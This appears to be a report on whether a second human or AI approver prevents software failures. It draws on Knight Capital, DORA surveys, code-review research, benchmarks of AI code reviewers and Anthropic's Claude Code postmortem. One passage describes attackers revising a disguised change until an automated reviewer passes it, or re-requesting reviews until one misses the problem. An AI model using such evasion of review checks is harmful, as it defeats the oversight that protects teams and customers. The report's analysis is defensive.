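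SOC 2 is a framework under which auditors examine the controls of companies that handle customers' data. Kosli reads one of its criteria as requiring authorisation before a change reaches production, which leaves open who may authorise it. Audits also take into account what a company has promised. A company that has told its customers or auditor that "a second developer" reviews every change has committed to more than one that promised "an approval". Cornelißen advises teams to find the exact wording and ask the auditor before switching on Copilot's approvals.

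Meta keeps Sarbanes-Oxley code out of RADAR, but this is one company's policy and doesn't establish that the law requires a human reviewer for financial systems.

### An accountable person or an independent check

People who disagree about automated approvers often also disagree about what an approval is for. On one view, the approver takes responsibility. Kosli's control describes someone who both understands the change and accepts its risk, and only a person with authority in a company can accept a risk on its behalf. Cornelißen makes a related point about promises to customers. A rule that requires one approval only counts approvals, so Copilot can satisfy it even when a customer was counting on a second person to review the change. He concludes that developers should not decide this alone, because somebody else made the promise.

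GitLab has built much of this view into its product. A team can allow GitLab's AI assistant, Duo, to approve a change, but its approval does not count toward the required number. GitLab also ties each of an agent's actions to the person who launched the agent, so somebody is answerable for the request as well as for the approval. The agent can do only what both it and that person are allowed to do.

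The trouble with this view is that an accountable person may approve a change without reading it. Cornelißen gives the example of a bot that opens thirty pull requests a week to update dependencies, until somebody just clicks through them. He thinks an automated review of a change is better than a human approval from someone who hasn't read it. A named approver who never read the change gives investigators somebody to blame, but doesn't keep the fault out of production. Cornelißen also sees a use for Copilot's approval when a repository has only one maintainer, because sole maintainers tend to switch off or bypass a rule requiring a second approval, whereas an automated review at least takes place.

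On the other view, a gate needs a check that the author doesn't control and a record of the result, whether a person or a machine does the checking. cubic's *Auto-approval* applies this view to low-risk changes. The company's software can approve documentation, tests and small configuration edits if it finds no problems in them. A team can first run it in a shadow mode, in which it submits no real approvals. The record is also getting easier to keep. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), software that reads GitHub's data has been able to identify Copilot's reviews through explicit labels since November 2026. An auditor could therefore list every change that no person approved.

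An automated approver also has advantages against insiders. Its separate account provides a second identity, and no manager can embarrass it into approving a change. But an attacker can buy the same product and revise a disguised change in a private repository until it passes, which he cannot do with a colleague. Even an undisguised change might pass if its author keeps requesting reviews until one misses the problem. GitHub lets users request another review, and Help Net Security notes that separate runs of the same model can find different bugs. A team that wants an independent check should therefore let a refusal stand until the code changes or a person overrules it.

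The two views lead to much the same practice for a spelling correction, since hardly anyone needs to be answerable for it. They differ over payments, where the loss may be large and a customer may want to know who accepted the risk. Cornelißen suggests letting Copilot approve documentation, tests and translations, while people approve changes to login code, payments and dependency files. A person would then have to approve the new timeout if it is in the payment folder. If the shop keeps all its timeouts in a general settings file, an administrator has to remember to exclude that file from Copilot's approval too.

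## Does a second human approver prevent failures?

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

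### The missing server at Knight Capital

Knight's trading system received each customer's order, called the *parent*, and sent smaller *child* orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part.

Knight meant this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The engineers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had started the old function, to start the new code. Power Peg had also become dangerous. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the parent order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved that count elsewhere in the system without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

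From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but a technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and nobody reviewed it. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a count to stop it and kept sending child orders. In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

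A second technician who knew nothing about trading could have found the server without the new code by listing the software on all eight servers. A short program that compared the servers would have worked as well. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have averted the whole episode, but the check had to come after the code was copied. A colleague reading the code in a pull request would have been looking before any server had been missed, and a manager approving the release beforehand would have approved an installation on all eight servers, as Knight intended.

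A code reviewer could have asked why the change reused a flag that still started old code, called Power Peg, on any server without the update. With a new flag, the eighth server, which lacked the update, would probably have failed to offer the new service but would not have started Power Peg.

If a double-check has the same invented cost and catch rate used earlier for a second approval, it pays for itself when the chance of a $460 million loss per installation is above about one in 1.15 million. But one disaster cannot show how often double-checks work. The SEC investigated Knight because its installation failed, and the order has no data on firms where a second technician also missed a server.

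### What DORA found about outside approval

DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has surveyed software professionals at many organisations for more than a decade. Its main findings on approval come from *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Almost 1,000 respondents reported how often their organisation released its main application, how long a change took to reach production, how long repairs took, and what percentage of changes degraded the service and needed fixing. DORA calls this percentage the *change fail rate*.

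DORA then sorted the answers into four groups. The low performers, 12% of the total, typically took between one and six months to get a change into production and reported that 46–60% of their changes failed. The other three groups reported 0–15%.

DORA found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a lower change fail rate. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, had already reported that outside approval went with slower delivery and slower repairs but had no correlation with the change fail rate. *Accelerate* concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process at all.

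If half the respondents had an outside approval process, the 2.6 ratio would mean that about 17% of that half were low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half. Most organisations with a change board would still be in one of the better groups. The low group also combines slowness with frequent failures, so the ratio doesn't measure failures alone.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. Faults are easier to miss in a large batch, and the batch does more damage when it fails. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation, and warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which makes the problem worse.

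That warning also points to a weakness in the survey. If organisations add approvals after failures, teams with change boards will tend to be the ones that had the most trouble beforehand. Boards could cut those teams' failures to the average, and the survey would show no association between boards and failures, even though the boards had worked. Organisation size may also matter. DORA found that companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and blamed both heavy processes and tightly connected systems. Each respondent also described both the approval process and the results, so someone frustrated with their employer might rate both poorly.

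The change fail rate also counts every failure equally. The release that cost Knight $460 million would count as one failed change, and so would a release that broke a button for ten minutes. An approval process that prevented only rare disasters would therefore barely lower the rate.

One sentence in the 2019 publication describes earlier research as showing that heavy approval processes were "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that more approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, because the same page calls the new finding of no link consistent with earlier research.

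DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, repeats the 2019 conclusions and cites no newer survey for them. The 2.6 figure is hard to update because DORA dropped its performance tiers in 2025. According to RedMonk (2025), DORA now sorts teams into seven archetypes, using eight measures that include friction and burnout.

None of this is evidence against a second approver. DORA recommends approval by a teammate over approval by outsiders, and it agrees that no individual should control a change from end to end. A rule that a teammate must approve every change is already dual control. DORA objects to approvers who are too far from the code to understand it. A change board might well approve the ten-second timeout because it lacks that understanding.

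### Experiments and studies of code review

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied *inspections*, formal reviews in which several people read the same code and record its faults. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) reported universal agreement that inspections were effective but described their economics as uncertain. Paying four people to read the same code makes sense only if the extra readers find enough additional faults.

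In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested whether more reviewers find more defects, using a commercial product that professional developers were still writing. For each inspection, the researchers randomly assigned one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two teams, they also varied whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. None of these variations significantly changed how effectively the inspections found defects, but some combinations greatly increased how long the inspections took.

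This is the most direct test of extra reviewers here, and it gives little support to adding them. But an experiment with 11 reviewers on one product could easily miss a moderate benefit. Even the smallest team had an author and one reviewer, so the experiment compared two people with three or more and did not test whether one reviewer is better than none.

*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) used records from three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. It found that software quality was significantly linked to the share of changes that anyone had reviewed, how much reviewers took part and how well they knew the subject. An earlier analysis of the same projects estimated that a component with low review coverage could have up to two additional defects after release, and one with low participation up to five.

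The larger figure for participation suggests that an approval from someone who barely looked at the change does little to prevent faults, although both figures are upper ends of estimates. The study was also observational. A team in a hurry may both skip reviews and write worse code, so the hurry may have caused some of the faults linked to missing reviews.

Many projects have independently settled on a similar number of reviewers. Peter Rigby and Christian Bird (2013), in *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices*, compared projects at Microsoft, AMD and Google with open-source projects such as Apache and Linux. Despite large differences between the organisations, a review typically involved two reviewers besides the author. Projects may stop at two because another reviewer would add little or because no one else volunteers, and common practice alone doesn't show which.

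Reviewers also spend much of their effort on things other than faults. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, 2013) classified 570 review comments at Microsoft. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% proposed improvements such as clearer or more consistent code. The 14% is a share of comments, so it doesn't show how many defects reviewers missed, and most changes may have contained none. A count of comments is therefore a poor measure of how many failures a second approver prevents. In Meta's trial on high-risk changes, for example, comments rose 6% after Meta assigned an extra reviewer, but most of the additional comments could have been requests for better variable names.

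### How many faults do two reviewers both miss?

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often the two reviewers miss the same faults. If each misses 40% of faults and their misses are independent, 16% of faults (0.4 × 0.4) get past both.

Reviewers with similar training tend to overlook similar things. The correlation between their misses, *r*, measures this overlap. It is 0 when one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same fault, and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. To include it, score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The average of the product of the two scores is then the share of faults both reviewers miss. By the definition of correlation, that average exceeds m × m by r times the variance of a single score, which is m × (1 − m). This gives the joint miss rate:

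joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 40% of faults (m = 0.4) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, or 28%, of faults. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 40. An independent second reviewer would catch 24 of those, but the correlated one catches only 12.

The second reviewer catches 12 of the 40 remaining faults, or 30%. In general, this share is (1 − m) × (1 − r). It is the quantity *c* in the earlier calculation of when a second approval is worthwhile, so the break-even point depends on how similar the two reviewers are as well as how good they are.

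The misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 75%. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall. Almost no easy faults get past both reviewers, but about 56% of the hard ones do, so both miss 28% of all faults. The second column below shows the effect of adding more reviewers of this kind.

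| Reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, with easy and hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 28% |
| Three | 6.4% | 21% |

A third reviewer in this example still helps, but most of the remaining faults are hard for anyone to spot. The timeout fault is hard to spot without knowing how the payment service uses connections, and ten reviewers who don't know that could all approve the change.

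A team can therefore gain more by adding a reviewer from a different specialty than by adding a more accurate one from the same specialty. If someone from the database team misses 50% of faults, but independently of the first reviewer, the two together miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. With a second payments engineer who misses only 40%, the joint miss rate is 28%.

Teams tend to pick reviewers who know the author's work. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that Meta trained to recommend reviewers. The most important of its eight features was how much time a person had recently spent looking at the same author's changes. Familiarity helps a reviewer understand a change, but a colleague who reads the same engineer's code every week may also come to share her assumptions. No study described here measures the correlation between reviewers, so the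 value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

### When each approver relies on the other

People may review less carefully when somebody else is also reviewing, which the joint miss rate formula does not account for. In what psychologists call the *bystander effect*, people in a group tend to leave a task to each other, and the same diffusion of responsibility can affect a gate with two approvers. The first may skim because a second will read the change, and the second because the first has already approved it.

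A modest loss of care can cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 40% of faults, but each of two reviewers misses 55% because they rely on each other. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 43% of faults, so two approvers let through more faults than one. If their misses were independent, both would miss 30%, and the second approver would still help.

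A related problem arises at Meta, where engineers can ask a whole team to review a change instead of naming a person, which lets each member assume that someone else will do it. Rigby and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 12,500 change authors, divided evenly into two groups. In one group, whenever an author had asked only a team, Meta's software picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned the change to that person. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, with no significant difference in the time reviewers spent looking at each one. Meta then adopted the method for all changes that had only a team assigned.

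The trial is good evidence that shared responsibility delays reviews. It did not measure faults, so it can't show whether naming a person makes a review more thorough. It also tested a case where many people could review a change but only one had to. Under a rule that requires two approvals, both people must act, so neither can ignore the request entirely. They can still approve without reading carefully, and time spent viewing a change is only a rough measure of how carefully they read it.

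Knight had a similar problem with warnings. Before the market opened on 1 August, one of its systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the trading system and the error "Power Peg disabled". According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody in the group was responsible for acting on them. Making one person responsible for reading them might have helped, whereas sending them to a second group would hardly have made a difference.

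The same remedy could work for approvals. A team could ask the first approver of the timeout change to check what happens when a bank stalls, and the second to check that the team can restore the old value on every server. Neither approver could then rely on the other to answer their question. Having each approver record an answer, not just click a button, also makes it easier to tell afterwards whether a review took place. When one approver is software, automation bias is another reason to give the human a separate task.

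Extra approvals also fall on people who are already busy. Research that Rigby and colleagues cite found that the top 20% of reviewers on open-source projects did about 80% of the reviews. In another randomised trial, with 28,000 code authors, Meta's software favoured reviewers with less work when suggesting who should review a change. When the suggested person lacked the right experience, authors chose someone more experienced further down the list. If a company doubles the number of approvals it requires, much of the work will probably go to the same experts, who will then have less time for each change.

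### Approval compared with gradual rollout and revert

An organisation that wants fewer failures can put its effort into approvals or into limiting damage after release, and the better choice depends on the kind of fault.

Suppose a shop releases a change to 1% of its customers first, and a fault in the change stops all their payments. The team notices within minutes and reverts it, so the shop loses about 1% of what it would have lost in the same time with a full release. A second reviewer who catches 30% of the faults that the first one missed would reduce the expected loss by only 30%. For obvious faults that the team can reverse, gradual rollout is much more effective, and it doesn't require a second person to read every change.

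If a fault stays hidden during the rollout, the reviewer is the better safeguard, because the rollout prevents none of the damage and the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching the fault. Rare faults often stay hidden. If a fault affects one payment in 10,000 at random, a first stage of 1,000 payments has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. The shop would need around 30,000 payments for a 95% chance. Even that many wouldn't help detect the ten-second timeout, which causes trouble only when a bank stalls.

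| Fault | Second approver | Gradual rollout | Revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment fails | May catch it | Limits it to the first customers | Ends it |
| Payments fail when a bank stalls | Catches it with the right knowledge | Misses it unless a bank stalls during the rollout | Ends it once the team finds the cause |
| One server keeps old software | Catches it by checking the servers after installation | Misses it if the old software causes no trouble until later | May make it worse |
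| A change deletes customer records | May catch it | Limits the deletion to the first batch | Does not bring the records back |
| An insider's change copies customer data | May catch it, and forces the insider to deceive or recruit someone | Usually shows nothing wrong | Does not recover the copies |

A gradual rollout has to widen the use of a feature, not just the number of machines that have it installed. Knight installed its new code in stages, but the flagged orders that set off Power Peg did not arrive until the exchange's programme opened, so the early stages did not expose the servers to the conditions in which the fault mattered.

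Reverting made the loss worse. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Letting one on-call engineer restore an earlier version is reasonable for the two-second timeout only because that version still works with everything around it. At Knight, the orders had changed, so the old software was no longer safe. A second person might have noticed this or, under pressure, agreed to the same mistake.

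Automatically disconnecting Knight's trading system at a position limit would have ended the episode early, even if no one had found the missing server. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that stopped orders, and the positions grew to about $6.65 billion.

Rollout and automatic limits also handle a growing number of changes better than reviewers do. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the music-streaming company says it responded to the increase in merged changes by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things. If every change had required a second approval, the number of second approvals each month would also have more than doubled.

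The case for dual control is strongest when neither a rollout nor a revert can undo the harm. Restoring old software usually can't reverse a trade that an exchange has executed, a payment to a criminal, or the deletion of the only copy of a database. Since the damage happens when the change takes effect, the only complete protection is to stop the change beforehand.

Insiders are a different problem because they can design a change to get past the other safeguards. An engineer who wants to steal card numbers can write code that leaves every payment working, so the rollout looks healthy. She can also make the code wait until a date long after the release has reached every server. If she can release the change alone, monitoring may be the only safeguard left, and it may detect the theft too late.

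Dual control can make an insider attack risky even if the reviewer misses some disguised changes. If each attempt has a 30% chance of exposure, an insider who needs three successful changes has only about a 34% chance of getting them all through, assuming the reviews are independent. A reviewer who catches 30% of accidental faults still lets 70% reach production, but the same chance of exposure may deter an insider, who could lose her job or go to prison. This report has no measurements of how often insiders are deterred, because an attack that nobody attempts leaves no record.

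Both cases require the second person to check the action itself. Before a script deletes old customer accounts, for example, the approver should see the list of accounts it will delete, and the script should not run if the list changes afterwards. An approver who reads only the code may confirm that it deletes every account on the list but not notice that somebody has supplied the wrong list.

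## How many faults does an automated reviewer catch?

An automated reviewer can read every change, including the thousands that no second person has time to read. Published estimates of the share of faults it catches range from 8% to 80%. The estimates differ so much because researchers tested different products and models, chose different faults, and counted catches differently.

### How a review works

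The simplest automated reviewer is a language model prompted to find faults in the changed lines. For the timeout change, the model would see a 2 become a 10, perhaps with a note from the author that customers of slow banks can't pay. Neither the change nor the note shows that a waiting request holds a connection open. The model has to read other files to discover that, and it may have to run the service.

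OpenAI tested how much an automated reviewer improves when it can read the whole repository and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the company's GPT-5 model found many serious problems from the changed lines alone but also raised many false alarms. With the extra access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

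Automated reviewers that can run code don't do so often. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded what ten models did during their reviews. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code only 8%.

Some products divide the work among several copies of a model. *Code Review* describes the reviewer sold by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each suspected fault against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The software removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them beside the relevant lines. It labels a finding "important" if the author should fix it before merging, "nit" if it is minor, and "pre-existing" if it predates the change.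 A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average.

More agents don't necessarily find many more faults. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol review changes containing bugs that people had found only after the merge. One agent caught 49.0% of the bugs at $2.03 per change. Pooling five independent reviews raised this to 53.6%, at $11.47. Asking a single agent for a more comprehensive list caught 54.0%, at $1.81. Anthropic's agents each have a different task, so they may gain more from working in parallel than five agents with the same task.

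Some evidence supports verifying an automated reviewer's findings in a separate step. *OpenCodeReview* describes a filter that tries to disprove each finding the first agent reports. The filter is given the changed lines but not the first agent's exploration of the repository, so that it doesn't repeat that agent's reasoning. It removed invented faults without reducing the share of real faults found.

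### Missed faults and false alarms

A reviewer that reports every suspicion will miss less but raise more false alarms. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT, and showed that it could adjust how aggressively the critic looked for problems. For its current reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth making:

value of a comment = P(correct) × loss avoided − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

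Suppose a comment has a 10% chance of being correct, takes $30 of an engineer's time to check, and costs another $20 in lost trust if it is wrong. If the fault it reports would cost $200, the comment's expected value is (0.1 × $200) − $30 − (0.9 × $20) = −$28, and the reviewer should leave it out. If the fault would stop all payments and cost $100,000, the comment is worth almost $10,000.

OpenAI accepted more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers bypass a tool that raises too many of them. This is reasonable for a reviewer that only gives advice. But if the reviewer's approval counts at the gate, a fault it misses passes the gate, so a team might accept far more false alarms on payment code than on documentation. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

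### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own reviewers

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly every pull request it opens. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures don't measure how many failures the comments prevented, and Anthropic doesn't define "substantive".

Code Review found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 per pull request. In those with fewer than 50 changed lines, it found problems in 31%, averaging 0.5. That is less than 7.5 findings per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. Small changes may have more faults per line, or the reviewer may miss a larger share of the faults in large ones. The figures don't show which, because nobody knows how many faults the changes contained.

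A team shouldn't block every change that has a finding, because that would stop 310 of every 1,000 small changes, while only about two in 1,000 changes at Meta were harmful. Code Review never approves or blocks a merge itself, but a team can write its own rule that blocks changes with "important" findings.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. It doesn't say how many findings they judged, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher. If engineers rated one finding in twenty and called 15% of those wrong, they would have marked only 0.75% of all findings as incorrect. Developers often ignore a comment without saying why. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments from automated reviewers in open-source projects had received a reply.

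Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a more useful figure. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that its reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had already passed whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so the test estimates *c*, the share of remaining faults that another reviewer catches. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the model it used or the number of false alarms. A useful comment is also easier to recognise after the incident than to pick out from seven others beforehand.

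Datadog, which sells monitoring software, ran a similar test with OpenAI's reviewer, Codex. The company reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and asked the engineers responsible whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined, which implies about 50 incidents in total. OpenAI published the result as a customer story, so it had a reason to choose a favourable example. The engineers also judged the comments with hindsight.

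An automated review can be worth its price even if it catches only 22% of faults. If a review costs $20 and an incident costs $100,000, the review breaks even when a change has a 0.09% chance of containing a harmful fault, or 0.06% if the review catches a third of faults. In the earlier example based on Meta's data, the riskier half of changes was above both thresholds, and the safer half, at 0.05%, was just below them. These figures leave out the time engineers spend checking the findings.

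OpenAI says that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. In a separate test on faults that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than of those in human code.

Cynthia and colleagues found a higher acceptance rate in 341 open-source repositories. Of 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex, 71% led a person to mark the discussion as resolved or say they had fixed the problem. The sample's dates are unclear, because some of the products came out after the stated cut-off of December 2023.

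Acceptance is a poor measure of correctness. The best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included code they could use, so they probably accepted some suggestions for convenience. An author may also accept a wrong suggestion just to close the comment, or ignore a correct one to meet a deadline. When Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common reasons for rejection were that the suggestion was wrong or that the design was intentional.

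### Tests on known faults

Researchers need a set of known faults to measure how many a reviewer misses. They usually take a bug that developers fixed, trace it to the pull request that introduced it, and give the reviewer that pull request without mentioning the bug. They then use language models to check whether any of the reviewer's findings describes the bug.

Yang and colleagues, who worked with GitHub's owner, Microsoft, tested models this way on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source repositories. The best model, Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found later. The second figure better indicates the value of a second approver, because those bugs had already reached the main code. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught only 36.4% of the bugs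 found after the merge, so models improved greatly in five months.

The test measured missed faults but not false alarms. For changes with bugs found after the merge, Opus 5 wrote an average of 6.78 findings per change, and about one in ten described the known bug. The others could be real faults, trivial remarks or mistakes.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower detection. It tested nine reviewers on 174 known faults from 11 Python projects, and the best caught about a third. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%, even though the judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A team that looked only at the comments might think it an excellent reviewer without learning what it had missed.

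The gap between scores on the two benchmarks probably reflects the age of the models tested. GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, appears in both. It caught 33.7% of the faults in Pereira and colleagues' test when it could revise its own review, and 33.4% of the bugs found after the merge in Yang and colleagues' test. The setups differed, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that Yang and colleagues' test isn't simply easier.

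A July 2026 leaderboard from the company Martian is one of the few comparisons that cover both missed faults and false alarms. Greptile, which sells an automated reviewer, quotes its results. 73.3% of Codex's suggestions matched changes that developers later made, and Codex had identified 50.0% of the fixes they made after review. Greptile's own product ranked first, with 76.2% and 50.6%. The leaderboard doesn't count faults that no developer noticed, so the true share of faults caught may be lower.

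| Test | Faults in the test | Share caught | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | About 500 bugs found after the merge | 64.2% | None |
| Pereira and colleagues, best reviewers | 174 known faults | About 33% | Judges rated comments for usefulness |
| Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist | The same 174 faults | 8.1% | 22.0% of comments not useful |
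| Martian, quoted by Greptile, Codex | Fixes developers made after review | 50.0% | 26.7% of suggestions matched no later change |
| Anthropic, its own reviewer | Bugs behind claude.ai incidents | About a third | None |
| Datadog, reported by OpenAI, Codex | About 50 incidents | About 22% | None |

Automated reviewers score far higher in tests with artificial faults than on real pull requests. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a reviewer catches most faults and raises few false alarms. The score was 0.847 on artificial faults but 0.066 on real pull requests. A vendor's detection rate therefore means little unless the vendor explains where the faults came from.

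### Faults that the changed lines do not show

Reviewers are most likely to catch a fault when it is visible in the changed lines. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the odds of catching a visible bug were 2.6 times those for a comparable bug that required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run to detect. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching the less visible bug would have about a 72% chance of catching the visible one.

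Bugs that are not visible in the changed lines may be common in large companies. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 800 tasks from two large private repositories, where performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code during training, which could have improved their results on those projects.

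Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An engineer who sincerely describes the ten-second timeout as a fix for slow banks could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

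Faults that appear only when the program runs are also hard to catch. In the first version of the CR-Bench test (*CR-Bench*, 2026), no reviewer found any of the memory faults, which engineers usually diagnose from records of the running system. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports almost no success in catching code that sends a separate database query for each item in a list, which works well with ten items but may overload the database with a million. The timeout fault also appears only when the program runs.

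The evidence for some faults emerges only as people discuss and revise a change. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested existing tools on multi-round reviews and found that the tools consistently missed many of these faults.

Many serious incidents may not come from ordinary coding mistakes. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) reports that one company attributed 30% of its severe incidents in 2022, each costing more than $350,000, to preventable low-level faults. A reviewer that caught every such fault would not have prevented the other 70%.

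### How three bad changes passed Anthropic's checks

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. One contained a bug that spanned several systems. The other two worked as designed but made the product worse.

The bug was in a change released on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also stores recent text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper but expires after a period of inactivity. Anthropic intended the change to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, so sending less text would save money and time.

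Instead, the software deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also kept later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug involved Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API that received its requests, and the model's reasoning feature. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10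 April.

Anthropic then ran Code Review on the pull requests that had caused the trouble. Given the related repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the faulty change, so customers could not have used it to review a similar change at the time. Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the other repositories, how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms they raised. Separate runs of one model can find different bugs, so a single success and a single failure are weak evidence about how the two models compare.

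The second change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make Claude Code appear frozen. Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and most did not change the setting themselves, so Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. A code reviewer would have found no bug, because the mistake was in judging how much quality users would give up for speed.

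The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the change on 20 April. A reviewer who understood the instruction could not have predicted that drop without measuring it.

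The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, Anthropic's staff and evaluations could not reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. InfoQ considers her findings consistent with the three causes, although Anthropic did not confirm all of them.

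None of the controls Anthropic announced afterwards requires another person's approval. More of its staff will use the same version as the public, and Code Review will be able to read additional repositories. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every system prompt change, and it has built tools that make these changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. A gradual rollout could have limited the damage from the caching bug, but only if some of the first users had left a session idle for more than an hour and then reported what happened.

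## Are a human and an automated approver two independent checks?

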